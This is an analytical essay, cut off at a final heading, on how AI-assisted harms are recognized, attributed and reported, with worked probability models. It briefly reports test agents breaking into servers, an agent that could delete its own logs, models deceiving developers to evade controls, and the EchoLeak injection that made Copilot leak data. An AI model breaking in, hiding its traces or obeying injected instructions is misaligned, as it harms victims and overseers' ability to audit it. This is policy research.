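In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. Most of the dates below come from the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

| Date | Event | Time since the first postmark |
|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2001 | Postmark on the first letters | None |
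| 4 October 2001 | Officials announce the first anthrax case | 16 days |
| 12 October 2001 | The FBI recovers the first letter | 24 days |
| August 2002 | Investigators identify the mailbox the sender used | About 11 months |
| 2007 | Genetic tests point to one flask of spores | More than 5 years |
| 1 November 2007 | Investigators search the home of Bruce Ivins, who kept the flask | 6 years, 1 month |
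| 19 February 2010 | The Justice Department closes the case | 8 years, 5 months |

Doctors mistook the first skin infections from the anthrax letters for spider bites and other minor problems. Larry Bush, a Florida physician trained in microbiology, made the first correct diagnosis when he suspected anthrax in Robert Stevens, a newspaper company's photo editor. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) notes that the last US case of inhaled anthrax had been reported in 1976. Investigators had reason to suspect terrorism only when a second employee of the same company turned up in the same hospital with the disease. The threats in the letters then removed any doubt. If the sender had used a common germ and written no threats, doctors might have treated the cases as an ordinary outbreak.

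Laboratories soon identified the strain as Ames, which scientists had first isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. A US Army research institute in Maryland had received it and shared it with other laboratories. The FBI collected more than 1,070 Ames samples from 20 laboratories to compare with the spores in the letters. Some of those spores grew into unusual-looking colonies, and scientists developed genetic tests for four of these variants. In 2007 investigators concluded that the spores descended from a flask labelled RMR-1029 at the Army institute.

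This narrowed the search to people who could have used the flask or samples taken from it. Ivins, an anthrax researcher, had created and maintained the flask, but some of his colleagues also had access, and he had sent samples to two other laboratories. Investigators checked alibis, laboratory notebooks, computers and e-mails. They found that Ivins had worked alone late at night before each mailing and couldn't give a convincing reason. He died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

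The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the laboratory work. On 15 February 2011, nearly a year after the case closed, National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) announced the council's main finding, that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it. "Consistent with" was the weakest of the reviewers' four phrases for a link, and meant that the data could neither confirm the link nor rule it out. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, and investigators had not rigorously examined that possibility.

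The reviewers took no position on Ivins's guilt, because nobody had asked them to assess the detective work. The Justice Department could still be right about him, but its case depends heavily on evidence about his behaviour.

### Why the germ would not reveal a chatbot

If the sender of the anthrax letters had been able to ask a chatbot for advice, the spores could have been exactly the same. A germ's genome can show what it descended from and sometimes whether someone altered it, but not who explained a procedure or answered a question. The anthrax in the letters wasn't genetically engineered, so investigators had no design choices to examine.

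Investigators also couldn't easily have inferred AI help from the quality of the work. The National Research Council couldn't draw any significant conclusions about the skills the sender needed. Even if a suspect clearly lacked the necessary training, the help could have come from a colleague or a book.

Evidence of AI help would instead have to come from the suspect's devices and accounts, the AI developer's logs, or a confession. Investigators usually need to identify a suspect before they can get any of these. CNBC's *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) describes chat records found after a fertility clinic bombing, when the authorities already had a suspect. In the anthrax case, investigators first searched Ivins's home more than six years after the attack. A careful attacker could delete a chat history long before that, and the developer's copy might then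 disappear within weeks. But old records can survive if nobody deletes them. Investigators read Ivins's e-mails going back ten years.

Investigators could search AI companies' logs before they had a main suspect, but the search might leave many possible suspects. The anthrax task force looked into 1,040 people, more than 400 of them in depth, and today it could ask AI companies about those people's accounts. Many of them would be scientists with good reason to ask about anthrax. If the attacker and 300 innocent people on the list had all done so, investigators would still have 301 possible suspects. The content of the conversations might narrow this down, but only if the attacker had used an account that investigators could connect to a real person. If the attacker had run an open-weight model privately, the developer would have no log.

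Suspicious conversations could also lead investigators to the wrong person. In 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army institute and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax. The Justice Department later accepted that the prescriptions could have been for an infection he had. It cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. A chat history full of questions about anthrax could look just as incriminating even if the user had an innocent reason for asking them.

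AI help is much easier to find when police stop a plot, because they have the plotter in custody and can search his phone. Failed plots could therefore easily become the first publicly known cases of AI-assisted biological terrorism, even if a successful attacker had used AI earlier. Such plots often fail. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin, a plant toxin, since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties.

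### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

If an attacker altered a germ's DNA, investigators could try genetic engineering attribution, which uses software to predict who designed a piece of DNA. Engineers choose which parts to use and how to arrange them, and those choices can form a recognizable signature.

The best-known test of this approach was a public competition in 2020, described in *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021). Teams worked with 81,833 plasmids (small rings of DNA that scientists use to carry genes into cells) from the Addgene repository. They trained their software on plasmids whose laboratories they knew, then ranked the likely laboratories for those whose origin the organizers had hidden.

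The winning team's first guess at the lab of origin was correct 81.9% of the time, and the right answer was among its first ten guesses 94.9% of the time. The best earlier machine-learning system scored about 70% and 85%. *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo, Soares and colleagues, 2021) reported 90% accuracy within the first ten guesses. Its method can also identify the sequence features typical of a laboratory, so an expert can check why the software chose that laboratory.

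These results are impressive, but they don't mean that police could name an attacker's laboratory 82% of the time. Addgene's plasmids are broadly similar, and their makers openly claim credit for them. An attacker may never have shared any DNA, and might copy another laboratory's style to mislead investigators. The competition put every laboratory with fewer than ten plasmids into a single "unknown" category, so a correct answer in that category didn't identify anyone. Crook and colleagues accept that the test greatly simplified the real problem.

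The software's confidence could also mislead a jury. Among the top 10% of teams, the stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 17.5 percentage points. The rankings were more informative, particularly for ruling laboratories out. Combined, the four winning systems could narrow 1,314 categories to 177 that included the right one 99% of the time. That would save investigators a lot of work, but it wouldn't be enough evidence for an arrest.

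### Detecting AI-designed sequences

Software that identifies which laboratory engineered a piece of DNA doesn't determine whether AI designed it. If a university laboratory used an AI design tool, the correct answer would still be that laboratory. If one of its scientists had asked a chatbot which published sequence to use, the DNA might be identical to DNA designed without AI.

A detector for AI design would need to learn from sequences known to come from people, nature and various AI models. It might fail on sequences from a newer model. Some AI designs also closely resemble natural sequences, and a detector would struggle with those. In September 2025, researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria. Palya and Nelson (2026), in *ADAPT*, note that these genomes were similar enough to natural ones for existing tools to recognize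 the type of virus.

No published test appears to reliably show whether AI designed a given sequence. Recent research has mostly addressed the more urgent question of whether a sequence is dangerous. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for known hazards, but researchers found that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past some of the screening software. Of the versions that computer models rated most likely to work, the weakest tool flagged 31% before an update and 99% after it. Palya and Nelson propose a five-year, $65–80 million programme to develop screening based on what a sequence does.

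The updated tool could flag a dangerous sequence whether it came from nature, a person or a model, and it should let a harmless AI-designed protein through, so the 99% is not a success rate for detecting AI. Better screening could prevent attacks, but the results wouldn't show investigators who or what designed the sequence.

Watermarks could make attribution easier. *Enhancing privacy in biosecurity with watermarked protein design* (2025) explores hiding a signal in AI-designed proteins so that investigators can trace their source. The method works only if the design tool adds the watermark, and an attacker could choose an open-source tool that doesn't.

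Records of the design process might be more useful, because they could connect a sequence with a particular user. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes logs that others can verify. Current records are easy to alter and differ between tools, so they don't provide a trustworthy history of a sequence. But even perfect design logs would miss an attacker who used an unmodified natural strain and got advice from a general chatbot.

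### COVID-19 and the limits of a high death toll

Investigators may never explain how a biological disaster began, even one large enough to attract the world's attention. COVID-19 has killed millions of people, and scientists had sequenced the virus by January 2020, but there is still no generally accepted explanation of how the pandemic began. Many virologists think the virus spread naturally from animals, while some intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident.

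The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) lists the pandemic alongside the anthrax letters and Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak as cases whose origins investigators have struggled to determine. Investigators came much closer to an answer in the British case, tracing the virus to a research site at Pirbright, in Surrey, but they couldn't conclusively say whether it had escaped from a government institute or a vaccine company that shared the site.

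Much of the missing evidence about the origin of COVID-19 is in China. An expert group convened by the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that China still hadn't shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or enough information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets and safety at its laboratories. The death toll created enormous pressure to investigate, but that pressure couldn't force the Chinese government to share its records. The death toll may also have made the government more reluctant to share them, since being blamed for millions of deaths would be very damaging.

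If someone deliberately started a pandemic with a chatbot's help, investigators would probably consider the chatbot's role last. They would first have to rule out a natural origin, then rule out an accident, and then identify who was responsible. While a natural origin remained plausible, police would have little reason to search anyone's chat history.

### Whether a deliberate attack would be different

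COVID-19 is arguably the wrong comparison. An obvious attack would set off a far larger criminal investigation than an outbreak of uncertain origin, with search warrants, subpoenas and intelligence agencies. After the anthrax letters killed five people, the task force spent more than 600,000 work hours on the case, interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses and issued over 5,750 subpoenas. *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* called it the largest investigation of a biological attack in US history.

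An attack that killed thousands would probably get even more attention, and investigators would now routinely check a suspect's AI accounts. If they found the attacker quickly, they would have a good chance of finding any AI help too. But even a huge investigation can take years to find a suspect, as the anthrax case did, and investigators may never get access to an attacker protected by a foreign government. Someone would also first have to recognize the attack as deliberate, and an attacker might try to make it look natural.

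Suppose investigators have a 95% chance of recognizing an open attack, a 70% chance of then finding the attacker, and a 60% chance of then proving any AI help. They would prove AI help in about 40% of the open attacks that used it. For an attack disguised as a natural outbreak, suppose the first two chances are only 30% each. Investigators would then prove AI help in about 5% of the attacks that used it, even though they would be just as good at searching a suspect's devices.

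## Laws that require logs and incident reports

Investigators would usually need a surviving record to prove that AI had helped with a biological attack. The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to keep logs or report serious incidents. But these laws cover a small part of AI use, and most of the EU's duties don't start until December 2027 or later.

### What companies must keep and report

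The EU's AI Act puts many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date of these duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

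| Law | Who must act | Duty | Time limit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers (developers) of high-risk systems | Build systems that can log events automatically | Over the system's lifetime | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control | At least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control; tell the provider and authorities about serious incidents | At least six months for logs; incidents immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
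| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure | Probably December 2027 in practice |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | January 2026 |
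| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | January 2027 |

None of these laws requires anyone to publish an individual report.

The start date for Article 73 is unclear. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay to most duties in Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. Chapter III contains the rules on which systems are high-risk, so companies probably have nothing to report under Article 73 until those rules apply.

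The AI Act is vague about what a log must contain. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs that help people identify risks, notice substantial changes to a system and monitor its use. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, what input produced a match and who verified the result. Hiring software has no such list, so a provider might record an applicant's score but not the text that produced it.

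Six months is also short compared with known delays in recognizing harms. In the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, a quarter of the gaps between the start of a harm and its listed date were longer than 485 days. In those cases, a deployer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the logs from the start of the harm about ten months or more before the listed date. Data protection law can require even earlier deletion.

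Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must first tell the provider, whose product may be at fault, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. National authorities must send reports to the Commission, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the reports filed under Articles 55 and 73 or publish them.

For AI medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. An injury in Europe like those alleged in the TruDi lawsuits would fall under the separate rules for medical devices.

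The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is much narrower. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers must report four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
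- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit deception.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and apparently cost far less than $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct met the test for deception. A report has to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include logs. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

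California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will send legislators and the governor a yearly summary without company names. Only a handful of developers are large enough to fall under the reporting law, so the office may have to leave out most details to keep them anonymous. New York's law is similarly narrow, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

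Other governments have gone less far or are still deciding. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also lists China and South Korea among the places with reporting mandates, but Chinese companies must report illegal content rather than injuries. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* relays a *Guardian* report that the Australian government agreed to consider such a mandate after an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but didn't tell the government until September.

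In the United States, a bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Department of Commerce within seven days. For now, federal agencies rely mostly on voluntary guidance. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes ten voluntary practices that three of these agencies published on 16 October for incidents in which an AI agent, during training or testing, does something significant that nobody instructed it to do.

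### Why Article 73 misses harms that nobody connects with AI

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, a suspected link is enough. The report is due within 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, even if the investigation is unfinished.

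Under the AI Act, no one has a duty to report a harm until someone connects it with AI, even though the 15-day limit seems to cover cases in which the cause is still unknown. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a serious harm. A hospital that knows a patient was hurt, but has no idea that AI contributed, isn't aware of a serious incident in this sense, so the 15 days don't start. California's law has the same weakness, since its 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident.

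Under the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, an indirect link between an AI system and a harm is enough to require a report, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. It gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis by an AI system. The guidance makes it harder for a provider to avoid reporting by blaming the doctor who relied on the analysis, but it doesn't help if the doctor never mentions having used AI.

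Harms with several causes are also easy to miss. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. The paper cites the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and pushed prices up without an explicit agreement. Each company in such a market could check its own software, find that it worked as designed and conclude that it had nothing to report.

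Lawmakers could avoid the circularity by making the reporting duty depend on whether AI was in use, as the US crash-reporting order does. For example, a company might have to report any serious computer failure if an AI agent had acted on the affected system in the previous 24 hours.

Requiring companies to report every serious failure in which an AI agent was active would produce many irrelevant reports. Suppose there are 1,000 serious failures a year and agents help cause 50 of them. Suppose agents were also active in 40% of the other 950, or 380 cases. Companies would file 430 reports, and only about 12% would describe failures that agents helped cause. But if companies would have noticed AI's role in only 20 of the 50 cases on their own, the rule would add the other 30. This seems worth the trouble for deaths and very large losses, though probably not for every crashed server. The regulator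 would also have to explain that a report doesn't mean AI was to blame, or the rule could cause hundreds of false attributions.

### A small firm's agent damages a supplier

Suppose that in 2029, when all of these laws apply, a Belgian furniture maker with 12 employees uses an AI agent to buy materials. The company built the agent itself with an open-weight model and runs it on its own server. One Friday night, the agent gets an error message from a timber supplier's ordering portal and tries to clear it by deleting every open order. Its login has far more access than anyone intended, so it deletes other customers' orders too. The supplier misses a week of deliveries and loses €300,000.

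| Step | Log | Duty to report AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the error and deletes the orders | Only if the furniture maker chose to keep one; purchasing isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list | None |
| The commands reach the portal | The supplier's server probably records the login, time and commands, but nothing that identifies an agent | None |
| On Monday the supplier finds the orders missing | The supplier has its server log and perhaps a backup | None; if personal data was lost, it may have to notify a data protection authority, but about the data |
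| The supplier calls the furniture maker | The agent's log, if one exists and nobody has deleted it | None; the owner can admit what happened or blame an employee |
| The model's developer could look for a fault | None, because the model ran on someone else's server | None in practice, because the developer doesn't know about the event |

The supplier would probably record the loss as a customer's mistake or a stolen password. If it sued, a court might order the furniture maker to hand over any logs it still had. California's and New York's laws wouldn't help, because the furniture maker doesn't develop large models and the loss is far too small.

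Other laws on computer failures might not reveal the agent either. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* explains that since September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give warning within 24 hours when attackers exploit a flaw in their products. But the furniture maker's agent used a valid login, so there may be no flaw to report, and the missing orders might look like ordinary misuse of an account.

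If the firm had used a model running on its developer's servers, the developer would have had a log, at least for a while. Anthropic, for example, normally keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days. But the developer wouldn't know about the missing timber orders, and if the supplier took six weeks to trace the login, the log might be gone.

The AI Act would help more if the agent did high-risk work. Suppose a small power company had built a similar agent to control equipment that keeps its grid safe. The company would have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. It would be both provider and deployer, so it would have no separate provider to inform, but as a deployer it would still have to report any serious incident it identified to the authorities.

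The provider's duties in Article 73 might not apply to the power company. The article covers high-risk systems "placed on the Union market", which the Act distinguishes from systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A regulator or court could well read the article more broadly. On the narrow reading, the company would still have to report under Article 26, but unlike Article 73, that article doesn't require an investigation after the report. The duty in Article 26 also starts only after the company has identified a serious incident, so someone would first have to connect the harm to the agent.

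### What researchers want companies to record

A log that only showed the deletion command wouldn't explain why the agent sent it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want developers and deployers to keep three kinds of information:

- Activity logs, including the instructions an agent received, the web pages or messages it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each step.
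- Documentation of the system, including the exact model version, its settings and a history of changes, so that investigators can try to reproduce the event.
- Information about the agent's tools, such as what they allowed it to do, how it got access, which errors they returned and what state they were in before and after it used them.

An investigator could use these records to find several causes of the missing timber orders. The agent misunderstood an error message, its login gave it too much access, and the software around the model didn't require a person to confirm a mass deletion. Each cause needs a different fix. The agent's written reasoning might show how it misread the message, though Ezell and colleagues caution that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

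EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public accounts describe what could happen, but without Copilot's logs and documentation, outsiders can't tell whether it failed to distinguish the instructions from a user's request or classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. They also can't properly judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

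Ezell and colleagues propose that companies include redacted logs in incident reports and give investigators the complete logs on request. Companies would store the complete logs for a limited period, which they would extend if an investigation needed more time. They could also keep logs longer when an agent handles money, has access to a user's accounts or views material about weapons.

Even complete logs don't help a victim who doesn't know whom to ask for them. Chan and other researchers have also proposed identifiers for AI agents, so that people and computers dealing with an agent could recognize it. If the furniture maker's agent had sent one with its commands, the supplier's log would have shown on Monday that an agent had deleted the orders. But someone running an open-weight model could leave out the identifier or copy another agent's. The supplier could refuse automated commands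 without a valid identifier, but it would first have to distinguish an agent from an employee using the same login.

Governments would also have to decide who receives reports and what happens next. Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They conclude that a reporting system usually works better if it aims either to learn from mistakes or to hold people responsible, but not both, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer their mistakes.

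Aviation's voluntary reporting programme is a good example of a system for learning from safety problems. The FAA, which regulates airlines, has NASA run it. NASA can't punish airlines, and it can promise anonymity to people who report. A similar body for AI could collect reports of near misses, while regulators still received mandatory reports of serious harm.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of sources. In the pesticide industry, farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories contribute information. For AI agents, a supplier could report that someone had deleted its orders, and a customer could report that an agent had behaved oddly the same night. Someone comparing the two reports might connect them even if neither company had.

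### Privacy, trade secrets, lawsuits and tampering

Chatbot conversations are already sensitive, and an agent's log may contain even more information about outsiders. The furniture maker's log could include emails from the supplier's staff, other customers' prices and passwords the agent used. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and the cost of storage. Some business customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, and a strict duty to keep logs could end these agreements. Ezell and colleagues would instead restrict which customers can get them, which protects privacy but leaves a gap in the evidence.

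Developers also worry about revealing trade secrets, because investigators may need unpublished instructions, training details or direct access to a model. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators examine models on the developer's premises, which is reasonable for a major accident but far too expensive for every minor failure, such as a lost order. California lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish if they keep the full versions for five years.

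Legal exposure is probably a company's strongest reason not to report an incident, because the report can become evidence against it. Italy has had criminal penalties since 30 September 2026 for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk systems, according to Mondaq. The Australian review that recommended considering mandatory reports also suggested considering a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Mandatory reports and the new offence are each defensible, but together they could discourage companies from looking for incidents they would have to report.

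Lawmakers could bar prosecutors from using a company's prompt, honest incident report as evidence against it. The company should still be responsible for the harm itself, or a careless company could escape responsibility just by reporting the incident. Penalties for failing to report also help only if they are large enough. California's law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The state can fine such a company up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, which is small relative to its revenue.

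Someone could also change the logs. Article 73 forbids a provider to alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, unless it tells the authorities first. But a provider that never connects the harm with AI could overwrite the evidence in a routine update.

An AI agent might tamper with its own log too. OpenAI's test agents gained administrator control of a server, and an agent with that access could delete its log. Companies can make this harder by sending logs immediately to a separate computer that the agent can't control. They can also give an outside organization a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone edits it. The fingerprint can't show whether the original log was complete.

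### When better reporting makes a field look worse

A new reporting law can make a field look more dangerous even if it becomes safer. Suppose AI hiring systems seriously harm 1,000 people in the year before a law takes effect, and the public record includes 5% of those cases, or 50. The next year the systems harm 900 people, but the law raises the recorded share to 30%, or 270 cases. The number of recorded cases is more than five times as high, although the systems harmed 10% fewer people.

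Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods by assuming that reporting bias stays constant, but a new law between the periods would change it. Researchers can allow for the change by estimating the share of harms recorded before and after the law, but their estimates may be very uncertain. If the share in the second year could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the 270 recorded cases could represent between 300 and 2,700 harms. Nobody could then tell whether hiring systems had become safer, and the trend would probably be "unclassifiable" under Mengesha and colleagues' method.

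Researchers could also compare a field covered by the law with a similar one that isn't. The EU's delay could help, because the duties for stand-alone systems start eight months before those for AI built into products. If recorded incidents jumped in December 2027 for stand-alone systems but not for AI in products, the new duties would be a likely explanation. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, since hiring software and industrial machinery cause different harms and some companies will start reporting early.

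In fields where AI can kill people, the severity of recorded cases could also help researchers distinguish better reporting from greater harm. Deaths are more likely than minor injuries to be recorded before a law requires it. If a field had 10 deaths and 40 injuries on record before the law and 10 deaths and 260 injuries after it, better reporting would be a more likely explanation than greater danger. If deaths had also risen to 50, researchers should suspect that the systems had become more harmful or that many more people were using them.

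Insurance claims and hospital records could help distinguish between these explanations, as long as the new law didn't change how people file them. Researchers would also need to know how often people used the systems, and to sort cases by the date of the harm, because a new law can prompt reports of older cases. They would need all these figures from before the law took effect, so for stand-alone systems in the EU, someone would have to start collecting them before December 2027.

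## How recognition changes the order in which domains appear

Reporting laws are only one influence on how soon the public learns of an AI harm. In the cases below, the wait ranged from five days to more than six years.

| Case | Best evidence of AI's role | Who held it | Recognition lag | What remains in dispute | Recognition probability in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | The agents' commands and OpenAI's test records | Hugging Face and OpenAI | 5 days | Whether to blame staff or models | Unknown |
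| Break-ins by Anthropic's test agents | Test transcripts | Anthropic | 3 to 9 months | Whether to blame staff or models | Unknown |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Records of Claude Code accounts | Anthropic | At least 2 months | How much Claude did; the Chinese state's role | Unknown |
| November 2026 outages | None found | Microsoft, the FAA and L3Harris hold the logs | Does not apply | Who was to blame for the ground stop | Unknown |
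| Minab school strike | Leaks about over-reliance on AI | The Pentagon | Over 7 months, to an unofficial finding | Whether AI helped choose the school | Unknown |
| Tesla crash in Florida | A file of what the car's cameras detected | Tesla, and the car's own memory | Over 6 years, to a jury's finding of fault | Tesla's appeal | Unknown |
| Cruise crash in San Francisco | Video from the taxi | Cruise | 22 days for the dragging | Very little | Probably high for driverless taxis, but unmeasured |
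| TruDi sinus surgery | Device reports and lawsuits | The manufacturer, hospitals and courts | Still only alleged | Whether the AI feature caused any injury | Unknown |
| Adam Raine's death | Months of ChatGPT conversations | His family and OpenAI | 137 days | Whether he would have lived without ChatGPT | Unknown |
| Anthrax letters (no AI, for comparison) | Does not apply | Does not apply | 6 years to search the main suspect's home | Whether the suspect was guilty | Unknown for biological attacks |

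Most recognition probabilities are unknown because calculating one requires the total number of harms AI caused, including those nobody recognized. Mengesha and colleagues refuse to estimate a quantity when its plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They consider the lack of an estimate a valid finding because it shows that the evidence can't support even a rough figure.

The lags in the table are probably shorter than is typical in their fields, because the table can't include a harm that is still unrecognized after ten years.

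### Which field the public notices first

Suppose serious AI disasters happen at random in two fields, A and B. Field A averages λ_A disasters a year, and the public recognizes each one with probability p_A. For field B, the corresponding numbers are λ_B and p_B.

Recognized disasters in A then also arrive at random, at an average rate of λ_A × p_A a year. In any short period, each field's chance of producing a recognized disaster is proportional to this rate. So whenever the first recognized disaster comes, the chance that it belongs to A is A's share of the combined rate:

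Chance that the public recognizes A first = λ_A p_A / (λ_A p_A + λ_B p_B)

Suppose domain A has two AI-caused disasters a year and the public recognizes 10% of them, while domain B has one every two years and the public recognizes 90%. A's first disaster comes before B's 80% of the time (2 / 2.5). But A has only 0.2 recognized disasters a year and B has 0.45, so A's first recognized disaster comes before B's only 31% of the time (0.2 / 0.65).

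If B is the first field with a recognized disaster, there is about a 73% chance that A has already had at least one that nobody recognized. On average, nine disasters in A go unrecognized before the public recognizes one.

In this example, disasters are four times as common in domain A as in domain B, but the public is nine times as likely to recognize one in B. B is therefore more likely to have the first recognized disaster, as it is whenever the ratio between the recognition rates is larger than the ratio between the disaster rates.

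A recognition lag makes the difference larger. Suppose the public learns about A's disasters a year late and about B's immediately. A can then come first only if B has no recognized disaster during that extra year. The probability of that is exp(-λ_B p_B) = exp(-0.45), or about 64%, so A's chance of coming first falls from 31% to 20%. With a six-year lag, about as long as investigators took to search Bruce Ivins's home in the anthrax case, it falls to 2%. If both fields have lags, only the difference between the lags matters.

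The model assumes constant rates, although people are using AI more every year. If growing use doubles the number of disasters in both fields, the formula without a lag gives the same answer. With a lag, A becomes less likely to be recognized first, because B has more chances to produce a recognized disaster before A's is recognized.

Recognition probabilities also change, as they did when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests. This is a serious problem for predicting the second and third recognized cases, but a smaller one for predicting the first, because the extra searching starts only after somebody has recognized something.

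### When the first recognized case is false

Far more disasters are unrelated to AI than caused by it, so even a low rate of false attribution can produce many false cases. If 100 unrelated disasters happen each year and the public wrongly blames AI for 1% of them, it accepts one false case a year on average, compared with 0.65 genuine cases from A and B together. The first case it accepts then has about a 61% chance of being false.

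If all the false cases fall in B, the chance that A appears to come first drops from 31% to 12%, ignoring the lag. If they all fall in A, the chance rises to 73%. That is close to the true figure of 80%, but only by coincidence, because five out of six accepted cases in A would be false. To keep false cases below a tenth of all accepted cases, the error rate would have to be below about 0.07%.

After the ground stop of November 2026, Head Topics' *FAA Grounds All US Flights November 13 2026 Due to AI Glitch* (2026) claimed that the FAA's new AI system "appears to have triggered the communications breakdown". Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) reports that Air Space Intelligence, which makes the system, denied this the same day. The only other national ground stop since September 2001 was in 2023. People feared a cyberattack then too,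 until the FAA found that contract workers had deleted files by mistake.

Most outlets did not blame AI for the 2026 ground stop, so the public probably won't remember it as an AI disaster.

### What a quiet record proves

If a field has had no recognized AI disaster for several years, it may be safe, or its disasters may be hard to recognize. If disasters occur independently at an average rate of λ per year and each has probability p of being recognized, the chance of no recognized disaster in t years is exp(-λ p t).

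Compare two possible rates, 0.2 disasters a year and 2 disasters a year, after three years without a recognized case:

| Recognition probability | Chance of silence at 0.2 a year | Chance of silence at 2 a year | How strongly silence favours the lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 55% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 90% | 58% | 0.45% | 129 to 1 |

Someone who starts out thinking the two rates are equally likely should end up 63% confident in the lower rate if recognition is poor, and more than 99% confident if it's good. At a 10% recognition probability, 27 years without a recognized disaster provide as much evidence as three years at 90%.

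Delays in recognition weaken the evidence further. If the public takes a year to recognize a disaster, three years without a recognized disaster are evidence only about the first two. With 90% recognition, this delay lowers the ratio from 129 to 1 to about 26 to 1.

Usually nobody knows the probability that a disaster caused by AI will be recognized as such. Suppose 10% and 90% seem equally likely at first. Three years without a recognized disaster then favour the lower disaster rate by only about 2.8 to 1. They also raise the chance that recognition is poor from 50% to about 72%, so the lack of recognized disasters is partly a reason to suspect that disasters are going unrecognized.

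We can be fairly confident that no driverless taxi has killed dozens of people in one crash, but we should be less confident that no biological attacker has ever had useful help from a chatbot.

### Estimating the cases that nobody recorded

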